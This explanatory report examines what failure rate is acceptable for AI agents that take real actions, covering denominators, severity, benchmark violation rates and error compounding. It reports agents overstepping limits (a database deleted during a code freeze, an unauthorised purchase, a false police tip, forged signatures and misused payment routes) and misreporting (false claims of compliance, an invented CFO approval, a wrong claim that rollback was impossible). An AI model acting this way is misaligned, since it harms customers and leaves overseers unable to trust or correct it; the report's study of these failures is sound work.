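# What failure rate is acceptable for AI agents that take real actions

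## What counts as a failure when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and repeats this until the job is over. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, edit records, run code and buy things. Agents sometimes fail, and anyone who deploys one has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. That rate means little until the operator has decided what counts as a failure and what to divide the number of failures by.

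*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks and recovery. Both parts can fail. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one hand-built multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then put out a final answer that no agent had produced. A customer has no reason to care which part failed, so it makes sense to compute failure rates for the whole system.

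A *step* is one move by the agent, such as a tool call or a message. A *consequential action* is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent email. An *interaction*, or run, is one complete job from request to finish. Most steps change nothing outside the agent. In a run that Wang and colleagues analyse, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 steps, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

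A hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent handles 10,000 interactions a day. Each interaction has 20 steps, of which 2 change a record or move money, and the other 18 look up orders, consult the returns policy or write chat replies. That makes 200,000 steps a day, including 20,000 consequential actions. The distinction is imprecise, because a chat reply that promises a refund may bind the retailer even though it changes no record.

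### Task failure and policy violation

A *task failure* occurs when the agent does not do the job correctly. A *policy violation* occurs when the agent takes an action that breaks a rule set by its operator, its user or the law. Either can happen without the other. Suppose the retailer allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase, and only after the agent has checked the customer's identity.

| | No rule broken | Rule broken |
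|---|---|---|
| **Job done** | The customer passes the identity check and gets the refund due. | The customer gets the refund due, but the agent skipped the identity check. |
| **Job not done** | The identity service is down, so the agent stops and hands the case to a person. | The agent skips the check and sends the refund to the wrong customer. |

The correct refund without the check is the easiest failure to miss, because a test that compares only the final state of the database with the expected one will score it as a success. Agents also commonly fail this way. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a batch of unintended actions by Claude. In most of them, according to the company's description quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead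 of stopping.

When the identity service is down, the handover breaks no rule but leaves the customer waiting. An agent that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but be useless, so an operator needs both the violation rate and the task failure rate. Not every refusal is a task failure, though. If a customer asks for a refund on day 45, the correct outcome is no refund, so an agent that declines has completed the task.

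Wang and colleagues put the distinction formally. A task specification is *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is a condition on the outcome, *I* a set of invariants (conditions that must keep holding), *A* the set of authorised actions and *B* a budget of resources. Write *x*ₜ for the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the action taken there, and *T* for the end of the run. Then:

- Task completion requires that *G* is true of the final state.
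- Policy-compliant completion requires in addition that *a*ₜ belongs to *A* for every *t*, and that each invariant holds wherever it applies.
- Safe termination permits the run to end in an abstention or a handover that the specification provides for.

*G* applies to one moment and *A* applies to every step, so a good ending cannot cancel an earlier violation. An agent that corrects its own malformed tool call has recovered from an error, but one that discloses data without authorisation has failed, in Wang and colleagues' terms, whatever its final answer. The Alex Turner run failed both ways: *G* required a copied repository and a running server, neither of which ever existed, and the agent changed the user directory, which *A* did not allow. The retailer's identity rule is best treated as an invariant that no refund may exist without a matching check, because whether a refund is permissible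 depends on what happened before it.

### The choice of denominator

A *failure rate* is the number of failures per stated unit, and the choice of unit can affect the rate more than the number of failures does. The Alex Turner run contains one clearly unauthorised action, the renaming. That gives a failure rate of about 1% across the agent's 98 actions, 50% across its consequential actions and 100% across its interactions.

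The same thing happens across many requests. Suppose that in one day 400 of the retailer's customers ask for a refund after the 30-day limit, and the agent wrongly pays 40 of them once each, $30 on average. In this example, the agent moves $800,000 in total that day.

| Unit | Amount in the day (illustrative) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200,000 | 0.02% |
| Dollars moved | $800,000, of which $1,200 improper | 0.15% |
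| Consequential actions | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Interactions | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Occasions on which the 30-day rule applied | 400 | 10% |

The same record yields five correct rates, which differ by up to a factor of 500 because they measure different things. The rate per occasion measures how well the agent keeps the rule when it applies, so it is the one to use when comparing two agents. The retailer can use the rate per interaction to estimate how much trouble to expect from a day's traffic, but that rate would change if more customers asked for late refunds, even if the agent behaved as before.

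The failure rate per step is the easiest to make look good, because extra steps lower it. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so a run's length partly reflects its errors. If the retailer's agent failed repeatedly in this way and took 80 steps per interaction, the same 40 improper refunds would fall from 0.02% of steps to 0.005%, even though the agent had become worse.

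The dollar rate reflects the size of each failure, which a count leaves out. If one of the 40 refunds had been for $8,000, the dollar rate would have risen from 0.15% to about 1.1%, and every other row of the table would have stayed the same. But the dollar rate misses the many violations that move no money, such as deleting a customer record or leaking an address.

The failure rate can also depend on whether failures cluster in the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures compliance as the share of tasks with no violation, so a task with three violations counts the same as a task with one. If the retailer's 40 improper refunds had occurred two to an interaction, the rate per interaction would have halved to 0.2%, while the rate per consequential action would not have changed.

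Engineers often express reliability in *nines*. Three nines means 99.9% success, five nines means 99.999%, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. People in finance prefer the *basis point*, which is one hundredth of one percent, or 1 in 10,000. Four nines leaves a failure rate of one basis point. Both measures need a unit, such as interactions or steps. At the retailer, three nines per interaction allows 10 failed interactions a day, whereas three nines per step allows 200 failed steps. Five nines per interaction allows one failure every ten days. The 40 improper refunds are a failure rate of 40 basis points per interaction, or 99.6% compliance, which is between two and three nines.

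### Severity and reversibility

Counting treats all violations alike, and no operator regards them so. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a database: results in the wrong sort order are benign, and an unintended DELETE command is severe. Their method gives each violating task the weight of its worst violation, 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and averages the weights over the violating tasks only. This keeps the question of how bad violations are apart from the question of how frequent they are. The two then combine into a safety score:

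safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight among those tasks)

Suppose that, of the retailer's 40 violating interactions, 30 were of low severity, 8 medium and 2 high. The average weight is 0.3375, the share is 0.004, and the score is 0.99865. A day with 54 low-severity violations and nothing worse gets exactly the same score, though most retailers would much prefer it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the rare severe case, and they treat safety as a hard constraint instead.

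An operator can sort failures into *severity classes*, groups with similar harm and similar prospects of being undone, instead of using one blended figure. The operator then sets a *target* for each class, the highest failure rate it will accept there. How strict each target should be depends on the cost assigned to that class, which requires a separate calculation.

How far a failure can be undone depends partly on the type of action. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report by authors from companies, universities and civil society, lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent communications as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. It rates stakes separately, classing access to sensitive financial data as high-stakes, for instance, and scheduling as low-stakes. The list is a sensible default, but the surrounding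 system matters as much as the type of action. A deletion, for example, is permanent only if there is no backup. Timing also matters. If the retailer's agent enters a wrong delivery address, correcting it is free until the parcel leaves.

Resetting the agent also doesn't undo the effects of its actions. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to those annotations, returning the agent to its own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. They also warn that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments, so a customer could receive the same refund twice.

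### Three incidents

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying it out. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a "code and action freeze" was in force to prevent such changes. The deletion was a high-severity policy violation, and it was reversible. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand. An operator who relied on the agent's account would have wrongly classified the failure as irreversible.

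A few months earlier, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Although he had asked only for a search, Operator bought a dozen on Instacart for $31.43, including fees and tip. According to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. Operator also failed to choose the cheapest eggs. Those it bought cost $13.19 before fees and tip, and it had already seen some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. The harm was small, but Fowler hadn't authorised the purchase, and the same confirmation rule is meant to prevent much larger unauthorised payments.

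The third case is harder to classify. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the site contained no description. Fortune reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

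Whether the tip broke a rule depends on how one reads the instructions. They barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. But according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic nevertheless classed the case as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted. The formal definition counts any action outside a list of authorised actions as a violation, whereas Anthropic's instructions listed only prohibited actions, so anything unlisted passes. An automatic checker comparing the log with the instructions could therefore have counted no violations, unless it classed a false murder tip as "destructive".

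## How often do today's agents break the rules they are given?

Most measured violation rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that agents carry out in simulated workplaces. In tests published in 2026, agents violated a policy in anywhere from zero to more than 90% of runs. Recent models doing customer-service work usually did so in 5% to 10% of runs. The rate was far higher for some small models, and for agents that could finish the job only by breaking a rule.

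### Customer-service work

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, whose severity weights appear above, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks was τ-bench, in which the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds. They used 26 of its tasks, leaving out those with known errors. A language model then checked the full record of each run against four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amount, verify the customer's identity, and follow the policy even when the customer tries to get round it.

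Compliance here is the share of runs without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity weight, so a higher score means milder violations. The group publishes results on a dashboard, and the figures below come from three Holistic Agent Leaderboard pages: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

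| Model | Runs that solved the task | Compliance | Harm score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 93.6% | 0.400 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 94.9% | 0.375 | 0.968 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 35.9% | 0.300 | 0.551 |

Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, broke a rule in 64% of its runs, ten times the rate of GPT-5.5. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 is much less meaningful. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs of each task, but the dashboard's percentages are consistent with three runs of each, or 78 per model. If so, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five runs and GPT-5.2 in four.

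The harm scores imply that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 each committed at least one high-severity violation. GPT-5.5's score of 0.400 corresponds to an average weight of 0.6, and a medium violation weighs only 0.5, so at least one violation must have been of high severity. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.2. Rabanser and colleagues report that high-severity violations are rare among recent models, but even one in 78 runs would be more than 1%.

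Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common violation, for every model they tested, was a wrong charge or refund. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* still lists such errors as the most prevalent failure, even though the newest models break far fewer rules overall. Rabanser and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions, so some of the measured violations are miscalculations rather than disregarded instructions.

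Tests of explicit prohibitions give a similar overall figure. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on customer relationship management, the service and record-keeping work that their employer, Salesforce, sells software for. Of the 555 tasks, 165 contain at least one prohibition: a tool the agent must not call, another person's identifier it must not use, or a record it must leave unchanged. Each system attempted each of these 165 tasks once, and a program checked the prohibitions. The agents broke at least one in 232 of the 2,640 runs (8.8%). A call to a forbidden tool counts as a violation even if the software rejects it, so some of the 232 runs may include violations that changed nothing.

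Individual systems broke a prohibition in 4.8% to 15.2% of these runs. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the lowest rate but ranked only 14th of the 16 at completing tasks. Claude Opus 5, which ranked second, had a rate of 6.7%. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid violations by declining a forbidden action, by doing nothing, or because the surrounding software never offered it the tool. This makes a low violation rate from a weak agent hard to interpret. But an agent can comply and still complete tasks. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an older table of 13 agents, the top entry combined 99% compliance with success in 78.5% of runs.

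Across the 165 tasks, the agents did the whole job within the rules in 1,764 runs (66.8%). In another 644 runs, they broke no prohibition but got something else wrong. Those 644 make up nearly three-quarters of the failed runs, and an operator who looked only at how often the agents broke no prohibition (91.2%) would miss them.

Such errors can be hard to see from the conversation. In one run, an agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply to the customer, its choice of tools and the order in which it used them all passed the benchmark's checks. The mistake showed up only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

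Violation rates are much higher when small models have to follow a long policy and any lapse counts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tests a scheme that compensates users for violations, using the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The benchmark mainly checks the final database and does not cover every obligation in the policy, such as getting the customer's confirmation before a change or following the communication guidelines. To identify the runs with violations, Hua and colleagues therefore had three language models label every run and took the majority verdict.

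By this standard, GLM-4.7-Flash broke at least one rule in 123 of 164 runs (75%), and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 151 of 163 (93%). Both are weak for 2026. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out in 2025 and uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. These results are a reason for caution about cheap models, but they are little evidence of how often the best models break rules.

Hua and colleagues also ran a stronger model, GLM-5.2, in the agent software OpenClaw on ClawsBench, a set of office tasks in simulated workplace services. They found violations in 8 of 60 runs (13%) and suggest that the rate is lower because the model is better. That may be true, but the tasks, rules and harness also differed. The labels are uncertain too. The majority verdict matched the human annotators' verdict in 24 of 30 sampled ClawsBench runs, and this 20% disagreement rate is larger than the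 measured violation rate. For τ³-bench, the verdicts matched in 27 of 30 runs.

### When a rule blocks the job

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks they cannot fully complete without breaking a rule, whereas in most customer-service tasks an agent can satisfy both the customer and the policy. The benchmark appeared in November 2026 and has 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations, including a retailer, a payments company and a university. In each scenario, the agent can fully reach its goal only by changing a protected item, such as a payment that lacks an approval or records under a legal hold. The user has left, the approvers are away, and the agent cannot send requests to anyone, so to comply it has to leave the task unfinished and report that.

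The researchers placed the rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran each task with and without *persistence*, meaning pressure from the harness to finish. With persistence, the system prompt contained instructions to keep working, the user's message ended with a request to "see this through to completion", and the harness sent up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. A program counted a violation whenever the server's records showed that the protected item had changed.

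Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models, which anyone can download, in 13,968 runs. Each cell below is an average over 2,328 of those runs.

| Where the rule was | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The models behind these averages fall into two very different groups. When the rule was in a document and nothing pushed the agent to continue, six models broke it in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. When the agent was pushed to continue, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. GLM 5.3 never broke a user-stated rule in 388 runs. Hardly any model has a rate close to the 43.6% average, so an operator would learn more from the row for the model it intends to use.

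The failure rate also varied with the kind of action. With persistence and the rule in a document, the models made an unauthorised transaction in 35.7% of the runs that tested for one, and destroyed data they should have kept in 50.0% of the runs that tested for that. When the user stated the rule, the rates were 3.3% and 9.2%.

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool, so failure to find the rule explains few of them. Lee and colleagues had another language model examine a sample of runs in which the agent broke the rule only with persistence. In 87 of the 98 document-rule violations in the sample, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Across all 178 violations in the sample, the reason agents gave most often was the user's goal, which they cited in 83% of cases.

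In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign under the name of an authorised signer, and the payment tool rejected the attempt. It then stopped and reported that the payment was awaiting a signature. After the second reminder, it turned to an exceptional payment route and noted, "But the docs say it is for 're-sending a payment the bank returned'". No bank had returned this payment, but the agent used the route anyway and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

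Half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before any reminder arrived, when the agent had seen only the opening instructions to finish, so the reminders were not the whole cause. This is awkward for operators because prompting guides commonly recommend such instructions, and they do make agents more useful. The results also suggest a simple precaution, which is to repeat an important rule in the instruction itself instead of leaving it only in a document.

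Anyone relying on the agents' own reports would have missed many of these cases. The judge examined 20 violations by Gemma 4 26B, and in 12 of them the agent's final report falsely stated that it had followed the rules. The same was true of 12 of 19 violations by Muse Glimmer 30B. In one case, Muse Glimmer falsely recorded that a chief financial officer had approved a regulatory return by email, then filed the return.

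### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A single run of each task gives an average, but it doesn't show whether the agent would do the same thing tomorrow. Two measures separate these questions. *pass@k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at the same task, and *pass^k* is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a given task, and attempts are independent, then for that task:

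- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k = *p*^*k*

The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three tries, is 80%. The second has an 80% chance at every task, so its pass^3 is 0.8³, or 51%. Its pass@3, the chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, is 99%, while the first agent's is still 80%. Someone who can try several times and keep the best result should prefer the second agent. A customer who wants one correct refund has the same odds with either, but the first agent's failures are easier to anticipate.

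Banerjee and colleagues ran each of their 555 tasks three times, so we can see where real systems fall between these extremes. The last column below is the cube of the mean success rate, which is what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard for the system.

| System | Mean success | pass^3 | Cube of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% | 57.8% |
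| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% | 25.1% |

Every system scores lower when it has to succeed three times, but the drop is much smaller than it would be if failures were spread randomly across tasks. Failures are concentrated in particular tasks, so an operator can find many of them by testing and send those tasks to a person. Some failures are still unpredictable. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but in the third it failed 15 tasks it had solved in the second and solved 15 it had failed.

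Rabanser and colleagues measure the same property with an outcome consistency score, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the observed success rate. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. GPT-5.5 scores 0.829 on τ-bench, which means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results if each task had three runs. Given its overall success rate of 79.5%, this implies that it solved 18 or 19 tasks (about 70%) every time. Consistent failure also raises the score, and Claude 3 Haiku gets 0.761 because it consistently failed most tasks.

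Wherever the provider allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues turned off the randomness in how language models choose words, but outcomes still varied. They attribute this to small numerical differences in how servers process requests. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. On their second benchmark, GAIA, a set of 165 general research tasks involving web browsing and files, overall reliability barely improved over 24 months of model releases.

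Violation rates are also harder to interpret because agents behave inconsistently. If an agent breaks a rule in one out of every five runs of a task, a benchmark that runs the task once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The violation rates from CRM-Agent-Bench and Unfinished-Bench come from running each task once under each condition. They are reasonable averages across many tasks, but one clean run of a particular task is weak evidence that the agent will comply the next time it does that task.

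### Why the figures differ so widely

All the rates below use the run as the unit, so the denominator does not explain the differences between them.

| Source | Models and tasks | Runs | What counts as a violation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 12 open models; user states a rule that blocks the goal; no persistence | 2,328 | Protected item changed | 4.7% |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | GPT-5.5; airline service | Apparently 78 | Judge finds a breach of any of four rules | 6.4% |
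| Banerjee and colleagues | 16 systems; business tasks with a prohibition | 2,640 | Forbidden tool, identifier or change, including some blocked attempts | 8.8% |
| Hua and colleagues | GLM-5.2; office tasks | 60 | Any breach of policy, by majority of three judges | 13% |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 open models; rule in a document blocks the goal; persistence | 2,328 | Protected item changed | 43.6% |
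| Hua and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash; airline and retail service | 164 | Any breach of policy, by majority of three judges | 75% |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B; airline and retail service | 163 | Any breach of policy, by majority of three judges | 93% |

How often an agent breaks rules depends heavily on the model, as the contrast between GLM 5.3 and gpt-oss-120b shows, but the rate can vary just as much for a single model. Muse Glimmer 30B broke a prohibition in 6.1% of the CRM-Agent-Bench runs that contained one. In Unfinished-Bench, it broke user-stated rules in 5.2% of runs without persistence and rules in documents in 76.3% of runs with persistence.

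The customer's behaviour can have an even larger effect. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a flight-booking assistant with 20 rules, varying only the customer. Across 50 prepared scenarios not designed to expose weaknesses, the paper's checks detected 28 violations per 100 conversations. The figure rose to 620 when a language model not trained for the role played a customer probing for violations, and to about 1,100 when a much smaller model trained for the role did so.

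These figures count detected violations, and one conversation can contain several, often of the same rule. The share of conversations in which the agent broke at least two different rules is easier to compare with the other studies. It was 4% with the prepared scenarios, 64% with the untrained auditor and between 86% and 88% with the first set of trained ones. Language models also made some of the judgements in this scoring. When Mishra and colleagues rescored the conversations using only fixed checks, trained auditors still found violations of 55% of the rules, compared with 5% for a static set of tests. A low violation rate may therefore mean only that the test did not push the agent very hard.

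The reported violation rate also depends on how many rules a study checks. Hua and colleagues count a run as violating if the agent breaks any obligation in a long policy, including rules about how to talk to customers. Banerjee and colleagues check only the prohibitions that a task's author wrote down, so an agent could skip a customer's confirmation undetected unless the author tested for it. Checking more rules will nearly always produce a higher rate, even if the agents behave identically.

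None of these figures measures how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Benchmark tasks are chosen to test something, and Lee and colleagues built every scenario so that obeying a rule would leave the job unfinished. Many real requests can be completed without breaking any rule, which would lower the rate per interaction. But real customers may be more persistent than simulated ones, and a company's policy may be longer and less clear than a benchmark's. Those differences could raise the rate, so an operator cannot treat a benchmark rate as a safe upper limit. The studies also don't report how often human staff would have broken the same rules on the same tasks, so they cannot show whether an agent is worse than the employee it replaces.

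The 8.8% violation rate from CRM-Agent-Bench covers only tasks that contained a prohibition. If the 400 late refund requests were the retailer's only such cases, that rate would give about 35 violations a day. Applying it to all 10,000 daily interactions would give 880. Both numbers are illustrative and assume that the retailer's customers, rules and software resemble those that Banerjee and colleagues simulated.

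## How do small error rates add up over a long run of actions?

A failure rate that looks negligible for one step can be serious over a long interaction, because the agent has many chances to fail. In the simplest model, each of the *n* steps fails independently with the same probability *p*, so the chance that every step succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Failure rate per step | No failure in 20 steps | No failure in 100 steps | No failure in 1,000 steps |
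|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail in nearly one 20-step interaction out of five. The number of steps times the error rate per step, *n* × *p*, closely approximates the chance of failure when the product is small. For example, 20 steps at 0.01% give about 0.2%. For larger products the estimate is too high, so 100 steps at 1% give 100% when the true figure is 63%.

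Operators usually need the calculation in reverse. To keep failures at or below a target *q* per interaction, the rate per step must not exceed 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*), which for small *q* is almost exactly *q*/*n*. Suppose the retailer sets a target of 0.1% per interaction, or 10 failed interactions a day. Over 20 steps, that allows a failure rate of 0.005% per step, or one failure in 20,000. If only the 2 consequential actions can do harm, each can fail 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000. (These figures are illustrative.)

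The looser limit of 0.05% has to cover every wrong action, including those that began with a mistake in one of the other 18 steps. A step that only reads an order cannot harm anyone directly, but if the agent misreads the order, it may then pay the wrong refund.

The same model also gives the longest run an agent can manage at a required success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write *p* for the step accuracy, meaning the chance that a step succeeds. The number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s* is then

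*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Each additional nine of step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, allows runs ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that gains too small to notice on a short benchmark can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. But an operator who needs 99% success instead of 50% has to accept runs about one-seventieth as long.

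The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy regardless of what came before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake, so any error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, but neither holds exactly for real agents.

### When errors are not independent

The *q*/*n* budget works whether or not failures are independent, because the probability that at least one step fails can never exceed the sum of the individual steps' failure probabilities. An operator who keeps the average failure rate per step at *q*/*n* will meet the target even if errors cluster, though the budget may then be stricter than necessary.

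How much stricter can be seen at the retailer. If 0.1% of its 200,000 daily steps failed, there would be 200 failed steps. Scattered independently, they would spoil about 198 interactions. If instead an agent that went wrong failed at all 20 steps, they would spoil only 10. The same rate per step is therefore compatible with anything from 0.1% to 2% of interactions. (Errors can also cluster across interactions, when many copies of one agent share a weakness, but that doesn't affect this calculation.)

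The budget requires a per-step error rate that applies to runs of the length in question. If agents make more mistakes as a run goes on, a rate measured on short runs will underestimate the rate on long ones.

Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect with a task that needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

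To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history lowers accuracy by itself. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Because they changed only the history, this is good evidence that errors cause further errors.

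Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but models that reason at length before answering mostly avoided it. They could also execute far more steps in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. This is encouraging for operators who use reasoning models, but the task was adding up numbers, which is very different from dealing with an annoyed customer.

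Evidence from tool use is less clear. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose file edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may have made the next one more likely, or the edits that failed may simply have been harder.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on artificial tasks of controlled length. In one task, the agent had to use a tool to discover each link in a hidden chain. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of 2 and 4 links, 87% of the time with 8, and 13% of the time with 16. If the failure rate per link were constant, doubling the chain from 8 links to 16 would have squared the success rate, leaving about 75%. The models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and judging by the percentages, each model probably had only 15 runs at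 each length, but the gap between 75% and 13% is too large to be explained by chance.

In Mittal's longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The drop may come from early mistakes carrying forward rather than more frequent new ones, since one error in an account balance can make every later balance wrong. Shortening the model's history, a common way to save money, made performance decline faster as runs got longer.

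Errors also concentrate at particular points in a task. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board. With 12 pieces in each block, the solution takes 168 moves. The models received the winning strategy in the prompt and made each move in a separate call, seeing only the current position. The error rate was close to zero on most moves, but on a few it exceeded 50% for o4-mini, which never completed the 168-move puzzle this way.

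Asking o4-mini several times for each move and taking a vote raised its success rate to only 16%, because voting cannot help when most of the votes are wrong. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, which raised the rate to 56%. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so the difficulty depended partly on the model.

For the retailer, an average failure rate of 0.1% per step could mean that one step out of 20, such as working out a partial refund, fails 2% of the time and the others never fail. About 2% of interactions would go wrong, roughly the same as if the errors were evenly spread. The retailer could prevent nearly all of these failures by fixing or reassigning that one step, but it couldn't identify the step from the average alone.

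### Failure rates over time

Steps are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of work, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) warns that this describes how much human labour the agent can replace, not how long it can work independently. An agent may take only minutes to finish a task that would take a person ten hours.

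Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, describes such data with a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next step or minute given no failure so far. In the simplest case, this rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per minute of the time a human would need fit METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. If the hazard is constant, an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of all one-day tasks would finish a quarter of two-day tasks.

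If the hazard rate is constant, the horizon at success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

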